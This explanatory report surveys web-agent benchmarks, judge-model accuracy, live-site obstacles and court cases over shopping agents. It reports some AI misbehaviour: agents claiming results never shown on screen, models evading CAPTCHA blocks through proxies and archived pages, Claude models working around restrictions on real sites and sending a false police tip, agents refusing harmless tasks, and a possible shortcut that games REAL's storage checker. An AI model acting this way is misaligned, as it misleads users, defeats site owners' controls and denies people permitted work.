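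Browser Use's grading also favoured a high score. A judge model labelled each run as a success, a failure or unknown, and people reviewed only the failures and unknowns. They could therefore correct runs wrongly marked as failures, but not runs wrongly marked as successes.

Akkil and colleagues' own version has 535 tasks. Each specifies the site the agent must use, and a script sets any dates a fixed number of days ahead. A person may solve a CAPTCHA for the agent, and the agent gets another try only if something outside its control went wrong. Two researchers graded every run against written criteria and agreed 95.9% of the time.

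Operator completed 68.6% of these tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original. Its success rate was 100% on Apple's site and 35% on Booking's, and attempts took between 29 seconds and almost 23 minutes. Akkil and colleagues also replaced easy tasks with harder ones and failed any run that finished on the wrong site, so the 18-point difference doesn't show that OpenAI graded leniently. Most of the team works for Emergence AI, which makes a competing agent, Agent-E. Their list of inconsistencies is stronger evidence than their Operator score, because anyone can check it against the published evaluations.

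### Online-Mind2Web

Xue and colleagues built a harder live benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 sites. They started with 650 Mind2Web tasks, many of which they had found to be expired or outdated. They kept 167 tasks from Mind2Web, chosen to be as different from each other as possible, and rewrote another 24. They took 34 more from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones for high-traffic sites.

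They excluded ambiguous tasks, tasks that were no longer possible, and tasks on sites whose bot protection stopped agents. The last exclusion is reasonable for measuring how well an agent navigates a site, but it means the score overstates how often an agent would succeed for someone who needs to use a protected site, for example to book a restaurant.

The number of steps a person needed determines each task's difficulty. The 83 easy tasks took up to 5 steps, the 143 medium ones took 6 to 10, and the 74 hard ones took 11 or more. Each attempt starts on the named site, and the researchers told agents not to use Google Search. Their search-only program solved 22% of the 100 tasks they tried it on, including about half of the easy ones but only 3% of the hard ones.

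Six agents attempted all 300 tasks, and people graded all 1,800 runs. One of the six was SeeAct, which Zheng and colleagues had built for their 2024 study of GPT-4V. The table gives the success rates as judged by people and by two versions of WebJudge, the judge model that Xue and colleagues built for the benchmark.

| Agent | People | WebJudge using o4-mini | WebJudge using GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
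| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 71.8% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 59.7% |
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 39.8% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 40.1% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 35.8% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 34.7% |

Three of the newer agents did no better than SeeAct, which dates from January 2024. Browser Use had the largest drop, from 89% on WebVoyager to 30%.

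The agents did much worse on longer tasks. Their average success rate fell by 31.6 points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard ones. On the easy tasks, Operator scored 83.1% and Claude Computer Use 3.7 scored 90.4%.

Xue and colleagues sorted Operator's errors by type. Wrong or missing filters and sorting made up 57.7%, often because the agent overlooked a number or date in the instruction or entered the wrong range. Another 19.6% were navigation errors. Most of its failures therefore came from mishandling the details of a request on a working page, which could also happen in a sandbox.

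Operator was also slow. On tasks it completed, it took 2.6 times as many steps as a person, and some difficult tasks took up to 44 minutes. Other agents used about as many steps as people when they succeeded, but tended to commit to one approach and get stuck.

### How WebJudge reaches a verdict

Grading 1,800 runs by hand is too much work to repeat for every new version of an agent. WebJudge automates the grading in three steps. Suppose the task is to find a restaurant with a free table for four on Saturday at 7 p.m.

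1. A language model lists the key points of the instruction, in this case the party size, the day, the time and an available table.
2. It describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Only screenshots that reach a set threshold go on to the next step.
3. It reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, then decides whether the run was a success or a failure.

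Step 2 selects screenshots because Operator's attempts often produced more than 100 of them. Giving a judge model all of them can overload it, but the last one alone doesn't show whether the agent set the right filters along the way.

WebJudge doesn't read the agent's final answer, because agents sometimes report finding things that never appeared on the screen. Xue and colleagues attribute many of the errors of WebVoyager's judge, which does read the answer, to such false reports. On their runs, the WebVoyager method matched human judgments 73.9% of the time with GPT-4o and 78.7% with OpenAI's o4-mini, while WebJudge matched them 83.6% and 85.7% of the time with the same models. But because WebJudge ignores the answer, an agent could open the right page, tell the user the wrong time and still pass.

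The strict rules for the final verdict, as reprinted in *FocusMem* (2026), require filters to be visibly in effect and numerical ranges to match exactly. If the task asks for the cheapest item, the agent has to use the site's sort function. An agent that finds the cheapest item by reading a short list could therefore fail, though the user would get the right product.

### What 85% agreement does to a score

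A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time can still give a misleading success rate. Let p be the true success rate, a the share of successes that the judge passes, and b the share of failures that it fails. The measured rate is:

measured rate = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)

If the judge is right 85% of the time on both successes and failures, an agent with a true success rate of 30% scores 0.85 × 0.30 + 0.15 × 0.70, or 36%. An agent with a true rate of 75% scores 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25, or 67.5%. The judge's errors raise the weaker agent's score and lower the stronger one's, so a 45-point difference shrinks to 31.5 points. A perfect agent would score 85%.

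In practice, judges usually err more in one direction than the other. WebJudge scored all six agents lower than people did when it used o4-mini, and higher when it used GPT-4o. The two versions agreed with people about equally often, but Operator's score was 13.5 points higher with GPT-4o than with o4-mini. The maintainers at OSU NLP, an Ohio State University research group, now tell developers to use o4-mini.

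*StructAgent* (2026) compares a similar judge's verdicts with people's on 150 runs. They agreed on 129, or 86%. The judge wrongly marked 14 successes as failures and 7 failures as successes, so the measured success rate was 4.7 points too low.

A judge's bias can also differ between agents, which may change their ranking. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* table lists scores from tests by Yutori, which makes the agent Navigator. Claude 4.0 had a higher success rate than Claude 4.5 when people judged the results (61.0% against 55.0%), but a lower one when WebJudge judged them (47.7% against 59.3%). Navigator scored 78.7% with people and 64.7% with WebJudge.

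Chance adds more uncertainty, even with perfect grading. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n tasks is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A 75% success rate on 300 tasks has a standard error of 2.5 points, which gives a 95% margin of about 5 points either way. Operator's 5-point lead over Claude Computer Use 3.7 could therefore be luck, and the four agents near 30% are effectively tied. Comparing two agents task by task would give a somewhat narrower margin, because both attempted the same tasks. But the margin covers only chance, and a biased judge or a site outage can move a score further.

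### From 61% to 97%

The best scores have risen far above Operator's 61.3%. By late 2026, the leaderboard on Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* had two agents above 97%. Hark's Handoff scored 97.67% and a newer version of Yutori's Navigator scored 97.3%, a difference of one task out of 300. The developers of a third agent, Blink, report a perfect score.

People graded the results on this leaderboard, so a lenient judge model can't explain the increase. Careerflow, the benchmark's official partner for human evaluation, has several reviewers assess each run. It charges developers $3,500 for the full set and passes part of the fee to the Ohio State group. It isn't ideal for the company under test to pay the grader, but companies often grade themselves otherwise. For instance, Browser Use's developers reported 97% using a judge they had built, according to Steel.dev's table.

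OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4, working from screenshots alone, scored 92.8% on live sites. The same model scored 67.3% on WebArena Verified, which uses sandboxed sites, a difference of 25.5 points.

Other published scores on Online-Mind2Web are much lower. HAL, a leaderboard run at Princeton University, has an *Online-Mind2Web* page where the best of 22 runs scored 42.3%. HAL has stopped adding new models, so its results describe models from 2025. They are still useful because HAL ran the same models with two agent programs, and which program scored higher depended on the model. GPT-5 completed 42.3% of the tasks with SeeAct, as HAL's *SeeAct* page shows, but 32.0% with Browser Use. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 36.7% with SeeAct and 40.0% with Browser Use.

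Zhu and colleagues therefore argue that developers should state whether a score is meant to compare models or complete agents. Models can only be compared if everyone uses the same software. A leaderboard where each company brings its own software compares complete agents, so Handoff's score doesn't show how good its underlying model is.

Agents have improved, but a score of 97% on this benchmark doesn't mean that they complete 97% of what people ask for. The 300 tasks are public, and developers can study the 136 sites. OSU NLP asks developers not to train on the tasks but can't easily check whether they comply. The benchmark also excludes protected sites, and most of its tasks are short. With so few failures left, it can no longer distinguish between the best agents.

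### Tasks from users

In all these benchmarks, researchers wrote or selected the tasks. For *BrowserArena*, 98 people submitted 109 tasks of their own. Two randomly chosen language models attempted each task using Browser Use. The person who submitted the task then watched both recordings and voted for the better one or declared a tie.

DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the five models that couldn't see images, came first. That ranking is uncertain because it is based on 109 votes spread over five models. A vote also doesn't show whether the winner finished the task, because the researchers wanted to measure partial progress and ignored votes that rated both agents as bad.

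On 25 of the tasks, new reviewers agreed with each other on the winner 57.6% of the time, or 83% excluding ties. GPT-4o matched the original voters on 68% of these tasks and o4-mini on 58%. Some of the model judges' apparent errors may therefore be ordinary disagreement about what counts as a good result, especially when the instruction is as loose as most people's requests.

The users also marked individual steps that went wrong, and the researchers used these marks to identify three recurring failures, involving CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners and going directly to a web address. The researchers then assembled a set of tasks to study each failure, using existing trivia questions for the one involving web addresses.

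The banner tests used 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably showed a privacy notice. DeepSeek-R1 never detected the notice, yet it reported finishing its tasks more often than any other model. The CAPTCHA tests used 220 tasks on the travel site Expedia, which blocked the agents. Most models tried a direct link, a Google search or a new tab. Claude 3.7 often switched to another website, and o4-mini tried the widest range of workarounds, including archived copies of pages and public proxies.

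Switching websites might be fine for a user who only wants a cheap hotel, but it would count as a failure under Akkil and colleagues' rules. The same run can therefore pass one sensible benchmark and fail another.

Going directly to an address was a milder problem. An agent that guesses which site it needs can pick one that is harder to use than those a search would have found.

### More sites and longer tasks

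The newest live tests are harder in different ways. WebRetriever, by Dong and colleagues, has 1,550 tasks on 800 sites. Industry experts, managers, data analysts and students wrote tasks for sites in fields they knew, including finance, healthcare and manufacturing. There are three forms of the test:

| What the agent has to do | Tasks | Best success rate, graded by people |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the right page | 1,000 | 37.1% |
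| Reach the right page with written instructions for the site | 1,000 | 45.2% |
| Reach the right page and report the right information | 100 | 21.0% |

An agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score on all three. In the last form, it reached the right page on 43% of tasks but gave the correct information on only 21%. WebJudge couldn't detect that difference because it doesn't read answers. These results are for 2025 models, so they don't show how the agents that reached 97% on Online-Mind2Web would do.

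WebJudge was also less accurate on these tasks. It agreed with people 71.2% of the time when it used GPT-4o, 75.1% with o4-mini and 81.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 85% figure is therefore specific to the tasks and agents that Xue and colleagues tested. The loss of accuracy matters most when success is rare. If a judge is right 75% of the time on both successes and failures, an agent that succeeds on 21% of tasks would appear to succeed on 35.5%.

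Dong and colleagues' own judge, NavEval, agreed with people 91.2% of the time. It reads the requests that the browser sends to the site, as well as the agent's actions and the final screenshot. If an agent searches for a table for four, the request will usually contain the number 4, even if the party size has scrolled out of view. WebArena Verified also uses network traffic, but checks it with fixed rules instead of a judge model.

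Where WebRetriever adds more sites, *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) adds longer tasks. The team asked 248 people to label activities in their own browsing histories. It kept 696 of these activities, used GPT-5.4 to combine related ones into longer errands, and then added tasks written by the team or the model. The 200 final tasks start from Google and involve several sites. One of the hard tasks is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a real game at each, travel between them, places to stay and local food.

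A single verdict on such a long task doesn't show which parts the agent got right, so Jang and colleagues split each task into about six requirements and had a judge model check them separately. On 120 runs, this method matched people's overall verdicts 92.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the Online-Mind2Web judge.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best, meeting every requirement on 44.5% of the tasks. GPT-5.4 did so on 33.5%. The results by difficulty vary enormously:

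| Model | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% |

All of these tasks are on the live web, so pop-ups and slow pages can't be the main reason for the difference between 97.8% and 11.0%. The 100-step limit explains some of it. Opus reached the limit on 39% of tasks, often because it was still gathering information when it should have been writing the requested document. It completed many more tasks when Jang and colleagues allowed 200 steps. A 100-step attempt already took about 30 minutes and cost $2.50.

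### Why a lower live score doesn't measure the sandbox gap

The difference between an agent's sandbox score and its live score does not measure how much worse the agent performs on the real web, as the scores of Operator and GPT-5.4 show.

| Test | Sites | Operator | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Sandbox | 58.1% | – |
| WebArena Verified | Sandbox | – | 67.3% |
| WebVoyager | Live | 87% | – |
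| Emergence WebVoyager | Live | 68.6% | – |
| Online-Mind2Web | Live | 61.3% | 92.8% |
| Odysseys | Live | – | 33.5% |

Operator scored higher on all three live tests than in the sandbox. GPT-5.4 scored 25 points higher than in the sandbox on one live test and 34 points lower on another, Odysseys. These differences are weak evidence of whether real websites are easier or harder than WebArena's shop.

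Browser Use scored 89% on WebVoyager and 30% on Online-Mind2Web. Both benchmarks use live sites, so none of the 59-point drop can come from leaving a sandbox. The drop is often misread as the effect of moving to live sites. For example, *Signal-Driven Observation for Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026) cites Xue and colleagues as showing that agents are up to 59% less competent on live websites than static benchmarks suggest.

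At least four things change between one benchmark and another, and some of the results above give an idea of their size:

- **The tasks.** Yang and colleagues ran one large open model on both live benchmarks. It took an average of 11.5 steps on Online-Mind2Web and 8.0 on WebVoyager, and it succeeded less often. On Odysseys, Claude Opus 4.6's success rate was 87 points higher on easy tasks than on hard ones.
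- **The grading.** Changing the model behind WebJudge moved Operator's score by 13.5 points without changing a single run.
- **The agent software.** GPT-5's score on HAL differed by 10 points between two programs.
- **The sites.** A live site may have unfamiliar designs, pop-ups, errors and bot protection that a sandbox lacks.

Only the last of these is the sandbox gap, and none of the live benchmarks measures it separately. The four effects also interact, so measuring each one separately and adding them up wouldn't necessarily give the total. For example, a pop-up does more damage on a long task, and a strict judge may fail a run in which the agent found a sensible way around a broken filter.

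Fault experiments such as *WAREX* isolate one cause of the gap between sandbox and live scores at a time. To measure the whole gap, the same agent would have to attempt the same tasks on a live site and on a working copy of it, at about the same time and with the same graders. Even then, the result would apply only to sites that had been copied and to tasks that the agent could safely carry out on the live site.

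## Why are logins, purchases and protected sites so poorly covered?

Booking the table for four is hard to test on the live web, even if the agent handles every page well. The obstacles are identity checks, a final click that can't be undone, blocks on automated visitors, and terms of use that may forbid agents. Each needs a different remedy, and a benchmark that solves one usually still faces another.

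### Whose account does the agent use?

It is easy to put a login form in a test and much harder to supply a realistic account behind it. Researchers have handled accounts and final actions in several ways:

| Environment | Account | Final action |
|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++ | The instruction gives a username and password | Has no effect outside the toy page |
| Mind2Web | Anonymous accounts made for the project | The tool records the click without performing it |
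| WebLINX | Shared accounts made for the project | Annotators stop before it |
| WebArena | Usually logged in already | Changes a database that researchers can restore |
| WebVoyager | Excludes sites that need a login | None, as the tasks are read-only |
| ClawBench | An invented person's details and a new mailbox | Software blocks the request |

For privacy reasons, none of these uses a real customer's account. ClawBench comes closest to the experience of a new customer. The agent acts for a fictional man in Toronto and receives his personal details, his CV and a fake payment card. Each attempt starts in a browser with no cookies or history. The agent also gets a disposable email address, so it can register on a site and read the confirmation email.

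Phone codes and identity documents are harder because they are meant to tie an account to one real person. Zhang and colleagues dropped tasks that require either.

Training makes the problem much larger. Yang and colleagues needed about 54,000 trajectories to train their agent on live sites. If every attempt required a new customer, the sites would be left with about 54,000 fake accounts. Reusing one account would avoid that, but the second attempt at booking a table would start with the first reservation already in the account.

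### Stopping the final request

Agents can affect live sites during ordinary tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

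ClawBench is the main attempt to test consequential actions on live sites without the consequences. It has 153 tasks on 144 sites, including purchases, bookings, job applications and reviews. People proposed the tasks for websites they use regularly. The safety mechanism works as follows:

1. A person carries out the task in the test browser, and an annotator identifies the one network request that would commit it. The annotator notes the request's address, its type and the fields it must contain.
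2. During the agent's attempt, software watches everything the browser sends. Page loads, searches and logins go through to the site.
3. When a request matches the annotator's description, the software saves its contents and blocks it.

For a restaurant booking, the saved request would probably contain the date, time and party size, so it would show what the agent had tried to book.

The software blocked the final request in all 153 human runs without blocking any ordinary navigation. Zhang and colleagues also checked 177,687 other requests from the agents' runs, of types that can change data on a server. Only 464 contained words such as "submit" or "checkout", and a manual inspection found none that completed a purchase or similar action.

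This is good evidence for the chosen tasks, but the tests still affected live sites. One agent registered an account with the scheduling service Doodle before the software blocked its meeting poll. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, a study of online merchants, De Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) warn that apparently harmless steps before the final submission can reserve scarce stock, create customer records or trigger messages. On some booking sites, choosing a 7 p.m. table holds it for several minutes, even if the diner never confirms.

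Zhang and colleagues left out tasks that involved several irreversible steps, uncontrolled changes to account settings, or payments or subscriptions with no safe stopping point, because their method needs a single final request to block.

### Who decides that a blocked purchase succeeded?

A blocked order never appears in the shop's records, so a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, has to decide whether the agent did enough. It compares the agent's run with the person's. It receives screenshots, video, network traffic, the agent's messages and actions, and the blocked request if there was one. The agent can take a different route as long as it reaches an equivalent result.

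The rules also allow some runs to pass without reaching the final request. If a site unexpectedly requires a phone number, an agent can pass by completing everything before that step. If the site rejects the fake card, the agent passes if it filled in the details correctly and tried to pay.

These exceptions matter because at least 104 passes, or nearly half, depend on the judge's reading of an attempt that never triggered the interceptor. The eight models' success rates add up to 215 passes in 1,224 runs, but the software intercepted a final request in only 111 runs.

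The table shows six of the eight models, along with the people who recorded the reference runs. A command is one instruction to the browser, such as a click.

| | Success rate | Median commands | Median time | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 61 | 10 minutes | $7.51 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% | 37 | 10 minutes | $1.02 |
| GLM-5 | 24.2% | 61 | 29 minutes | $0.64 |
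| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% | 39 | 16 minutes | $3.34 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 4 | 3 minutes | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% | 16 | 8 minutes | $0.11 |
| People | Completed every task | – | 4 minutes | – |

GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web but only 6.5% here. The lower score is weak evidence of how well it can fill in a booking form, because at least half of its runs ended before it had opened a website. Its median run contained four commands and no network requests, and in 85 of the 153 runs the agent itself ended the attempt. Zhang and colleagues report that agents sometimes refused harmless tasks because of safety policies, but they didn't count the refusals. Some of GPT-5.4's early exits may have been refusals, and others may have come from a poor fit between the model and the agent software.

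The judge's verdicts on GPT-5.4 are also less reliable than their 85% agreement with people's verdicts (130 of 153 runs) suggests. The judge passed 10 runs and people passed 13. These add up to the 23 disagreements, so the judge and people never agreed on a success. A judge that failed every run would have matched people 92% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the judge passed 51 runs and people passed 53. The same arithmetic gives 47 shared successes, so the model's score of about a third is much better supported.

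### Blocked, unfinished or wrong

Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 102 tasks. Zhang and colleagues examined 26 of these failures in detail and labelled the causes, giving some runs more than one label:

| Problem | Runs |
|---|---|
| A bot check stopped the agent | 8 |
| The agent stopped before the final submission | 7 |
| The agent got stuck at login or registration | 5 |
| The agent chose the wrong product or option | 4 |
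| The agent kept repeating itself | 3 |
| The agent invented missing details | 2 |

If the sample is typical, bot checks stopped about 31 of the 102 failed runs. Leaving those tasks out would raise the success rate from 33% to about 42%, and leaving out the login failures as well would raise it to roughly 50%. These estimates are rough because the sample is small, but they suggest that blocked access explains much of the low score and that many failures have other causes.

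Success therefore varies by type of site. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 10 of the 16 shopping tasks and none of the eight job-search tasks. The large job sites Indeed and ZipRecruiter were among those that blocked agents. On 68 of the 153 tasks, every model failed, although a person had completed each task in the same test browser.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the unfinished runs to the agent hesitating before a consequential click. Their main example doesn't fit this explanation well. The agent had put a cleanser and a serum in its basket at the cosmetics shop Soko Glam, and the run ended in under three minutes, while the agent was typing the street address. The shop's page had just sent a background request with empty address fields, and the interceptor had recorded it as a match. Interception is listed among the events that end a run, so the interceptor may have ended this one early.

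Other failures clearly came from the agents. One task was to create a Doodle poll with four possible meeting times. Qwen 3.5 did it in under five minutes, switching to the month view to avoid clicking through the weeks, which would have taken too long. GPT-5.4 got stuck on the calendar, tried to operate it with code, and gave up. Gemini 3 Flash sent the browser an invalid command and repeated the mistake for most of its 163 turns. All three used the same website, and no bot check stopped them.

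The scoring rules are another difficulty, because an agent that meets a barrier such as a CAPTCHA fails unless it solves the CAPTCHA, even if it respects the barrier and reports back to the user. Yet Anthropic's report treats working around restrictions as a fault, and Zhang and colleagues say that their benchmark is not meant for bypassing bot protection. Putting runs that a site blocked in a separate category would avoid rewarding agents for persisting and make the remaining failures easier to interpret. Online-Mind2Web avoids the conflict by excluding protected sites, but this makes it less realistic.

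### Holding the task fixed and changing the site

Most benchmarks test different agents on the same sites. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues instead applied a fixed procedure to different merchants' sites. They asked whether an agent could open the pages, whether the published terms were enough to decide on a purchase, and what evidence of those terms would remain afterwards.

The test used two automated visitors that identified themselves as bots. One only downloaded pages, and the other was a full browser running without a visible window. Neither tried to get past a barrier. At 105 of 555 merchants' sites (18.9%), neither could read even the home page. The share was 8% for sports and venue sites, 29% for retailers and 43% for travel sites, although the sample had only 35 travel sites.

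Twenty-five sites allowed the simple downloader but blocked the browser, while ten did the reverse. The choice of software can therefore determine whether an agent gets to attempt a task.

The researchers also examined four large merchants more closely: an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service. Three refused visitors that announced they were automated when they tried to open the offer pages. An AI assistant in a person's ordinary browser, with the person approving each step, could read all three pages. This doesn't prove that the announcement caused the refusals, because the two setups differed in other ways and the researchers never tested an otherwise identical automated visitor that didn't announce this.

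Even after getting into a site, the agent couldn't always tell whether an offer met the user's conditions. At the airline, it had to buy a ticket within a fixed budget that was fully refundable if cancelled within 24 hours. According to one page, there was no cancellation penalty, but according to another, part of the fare was not refundable. The resort gave a nightly rate without saying whether tax was extra, so the agent couldn't tell whether the stay fitted the budget. It could still reject the resort's offer because the cancellation rule was clear and didn't meet the user's condition.

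If an instruction sets a limit of $200 and the pages don't show the total, the agent has to guess, ask the user or go further into the purchase. A live benchmark could easily record this as the agent's mistake. WebArena's shop has every price in its database, so its tasks can have definite answers.

The missing information may be common. A larger assessment of 330 merchants applied fixed rules to the pages fetched by the simple visitor and found enough information to work out the full price at only 18, usually because tax was missing. The number of merchants that provide enough information is probably higher. When an AI model reviewed a sample of the verdicts on prices and terms, it agreed with only 57% of the failures. It often disagreed because the page did state the term marked as missing. The study also stopped before checkout, where many shops show the total.

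Results can also change from one day to the next. Between October 7 and 8, 2026, the response to a request for the same offer page changed at 13 of the 330 merchants.

All the automated requests came from one location in Ontario, and the researchers work for Evolutionairy AI, a company with a commercial interest in assessing merchants. The 18.9% figure probably still understates the problem for tasks like booking a table, because it covers only home pages, and sites often protect booking and account pages more heavily.

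### Can a website's owner forbid an agent?

The leading US court case concerns Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, whose assistant can shop on Amazon through the user's own account. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that a Comet update got around it within 24 hours. Amazon sued that November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping and for refusing to stop.

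A district court sided with Amazon on March 9, 2026, and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent off the site while the case continued. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit appeals court paused it during Perplexity's appeal and overturned it on August 4, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). The August ruling was the first by a federal appeals court on how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

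The ruling depends on how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user was the one who "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win its anti-hacking claims against Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the result could differ for a more autonomous agent, or for a company whose own servers contact the website. The court also left open claims based on a site's terms of use.

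This gives researchers limited reassurance, because training runs and benchmarks usually have no real customer and the browsers often run on the experimenter's own servers. That is closer to the situation the court set apart than to a shopper using Comet at home. The ruling is also preliminary and doesn't settle the law elsewhere.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but the court left its ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that now relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). It had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, the evening before. Users who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a notice that unauthorized agents violate its conditions of use. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself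 and appears to store customers' login details. Meta said in its launch announcement that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them.

Amazon argues that a shopping agent should operate openly and respect a site's decision on whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Amazon also has a commercial interest in the outcome. PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute* notes that Amazon has its own shopping chatbot and has tested a feature that buys products from other companies' websites. Perplexity contends that Amazon wants to protect its advertising and sponsored results.

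### Agents that identify themselves

A browser normally sends each site a description of its software, but any program can copy that description. Several schemes try to give agents an identity that a site can check. Under a draft internet standard from September 2026, an automated visitor adds a cryptographic signature to its requests, which the site can check against the operator's public key, so another program can't simply impersonate the operator. Visa introduced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to identify agents that shop for people. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, now has separate controls for bots that act on a user's behalf.

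These schemes could also help benchmark builders, because a site owner could admit a known research agent at a low rate or send it to a test account. But a reliable identity also makes an agent easier to refuse. By default, Cloudflare already blocks bots it classifies as agents from pages with advertisements on newly added domains. A developer whose agent can get in without identifying itself therefore has little reason to sign its requests unless sites offer something in return.

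The announced visitors that de Valois-Franklin and colleagues sent to the 555 sites had no signature and were not listed with any bot-management service. The researchers suggest repeating the survey with a signed identity to measure how many more sites would let them in.

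## Can replicas and AI-generated sites be made realistic enough?

Researchers who can't send an agent to a live website thousands of times can build an imitation of the site instead. *REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) imitates 11 widely used websites, including OpenTable (as OpenDining), Amazon (Omnizon) and Airbnb (Staynb). The other eight cover email, calendars, food delivery, taxis, flights, freelance work, professional networking and property listings.

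WebArena's shop runs general-purpose software, while a replica copies how one company's site looks and works. On OpenDining, one of the replicas, an agent can search for a table by time and party size, reserve it and change the reservation later. Garg and colleagues host all 11 sites publicly, so other researchers don't have to install anything. They justify the copies as fair use for research.

Several companies also build private replicas for AI laboratories to train agents on. Garg works for one company in this field, The AGI Company. REAL's sites are meant for training as well as testing.

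### A reservation that exists only in the browser

When a diner books on OpenTable, the reservation goes to the company's servers. On OpenDining, it goes into localStorage, a small store of data that a browser keeps for each website. Garg and colleagues also fixed the prices, the availability and the clock, so the same tables are free every time an agent looks. A test runs as follows:

1. The researcher opens a configuration page, which sets up the site for the task.
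2. The agent starts in an account that is already logged in, on a site without CAPTCHAs.
3. When it finishes, it opens a submission page, which captures the stored data and the agent's written answer.
4. A program compares the data from before and after the attempt. The agent passes only if every required change, such as the date or the party size, matches exactly.

If the task is to find information, a judge model compares the answer with a written rubric. Some tasks need both checks, and some depend on the account's history. In one, for example, the agent has to book the place where the user last stayed in London and remind the landlord of that visit. A few tasks are impossible, such as booking a flight that doesn't exist, and the agent has to report that they can't be done.

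Keeping everything in the browser means a reset takes almost no work, because clearing the store restores the site. Eight attempts at the same booking can run in eight browsers without affecting each other, whereas with WebArena's sites each attempt needs its own copy of the whole website.

The disadvantage is that no server holds data that could differ from what the browser shows. In OpenAI's launch demonstration, another diner took the table while the agent was waiting for approval. On OpenDining, this could happen only if a developer had written it into the site. REAL does have settings that simulate some problems. The taxi site can take longer to find a driver or return an error when the agent books a ride, and any of the sites can simulate a slow network. A researcher can repeat these problems exactly, which is impossible on a live site, but someone has to think of each one first.

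Browser storage also creates a possible shortcut. REAL lets some agents control the browser through Chrome's developer tools, which can run code inside a page. In principle, such an agent could write a reservation directly into browser storage without using the booking form, and the checker would still find the required change. On the real OpenTable site, the same edit would not send a booking to the restaurant. An agent trained only on the final state of browser storage might learn to take this shortcut.

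### What the scores on REAL show

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best among the models running on REAL's own agent software, completing 41.07% of the 112 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 38.39%, o3 34.82% and GPT-4o 14.29%. With so few tasks, the 95% margin of error on a score of 41% is about 9 points either way, so the order of the top three is uncertain. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Among agents with their own software, Anthropic's Computer Use scored 42.90%, while OpenAI's computer-using model scored 7.14%, or 8 tasks. The same OpenAI model powered Operator, which scored 58.1% on WebArena, so its low score here more likely reflects a poor fit with the test software than a general inability to use websites.

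People completed 96.42% of the tasks, although they had only three minutes for each one and no prior information about the sites. This suggests that the replicas work roughly as people expect. The agents also made mistakes that could easily happen on Amazon or Uber. On Omnizon, an agent that had to buy two items clicked the wrong button for the second one, then checked out with only the first in its cart. On the taxi site, agents opened the menu for scheduling a later ride and couldn't find their way back.

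This is reasonable evidence that the replicas test relevant skills, but weaker evidence that they are accurate. A person could also easily book a table on a site whose menus, error messages and cancellation rules were quite unlike OpenTable's.

### How WebForge writes a website

Building test sites by hand is slow. Yuan and colleagues point to TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated company, which took about 3,000 hours of work for 175 tasks, or 17 hours per task. In their own system, WebForge, AI agents do all the work in four stages:

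1. A language model drafts a task, a website to go with it and a solution. Its settings favour unusual ideas. A second model, with more cautious settings, checks the logic and rewrites at least 30% of the draft.
2. Another agent builds the site. It searches real websites for design ideas and collects real images, product details and news text, then writes the pages. Every navigation link has to lead somewhere, and nothing on the site may hint at the task.
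3. A third agent checks the site against a list of rules and repairs it. It also adds pop-up advertisements, cookie notices and simulated network delays.
4. A fourth agent opens the site in a browser and follows the planned solution, taking up to 50 steps. It rejects the task if the result differs from the expected answer or the same action fails three times in a row.

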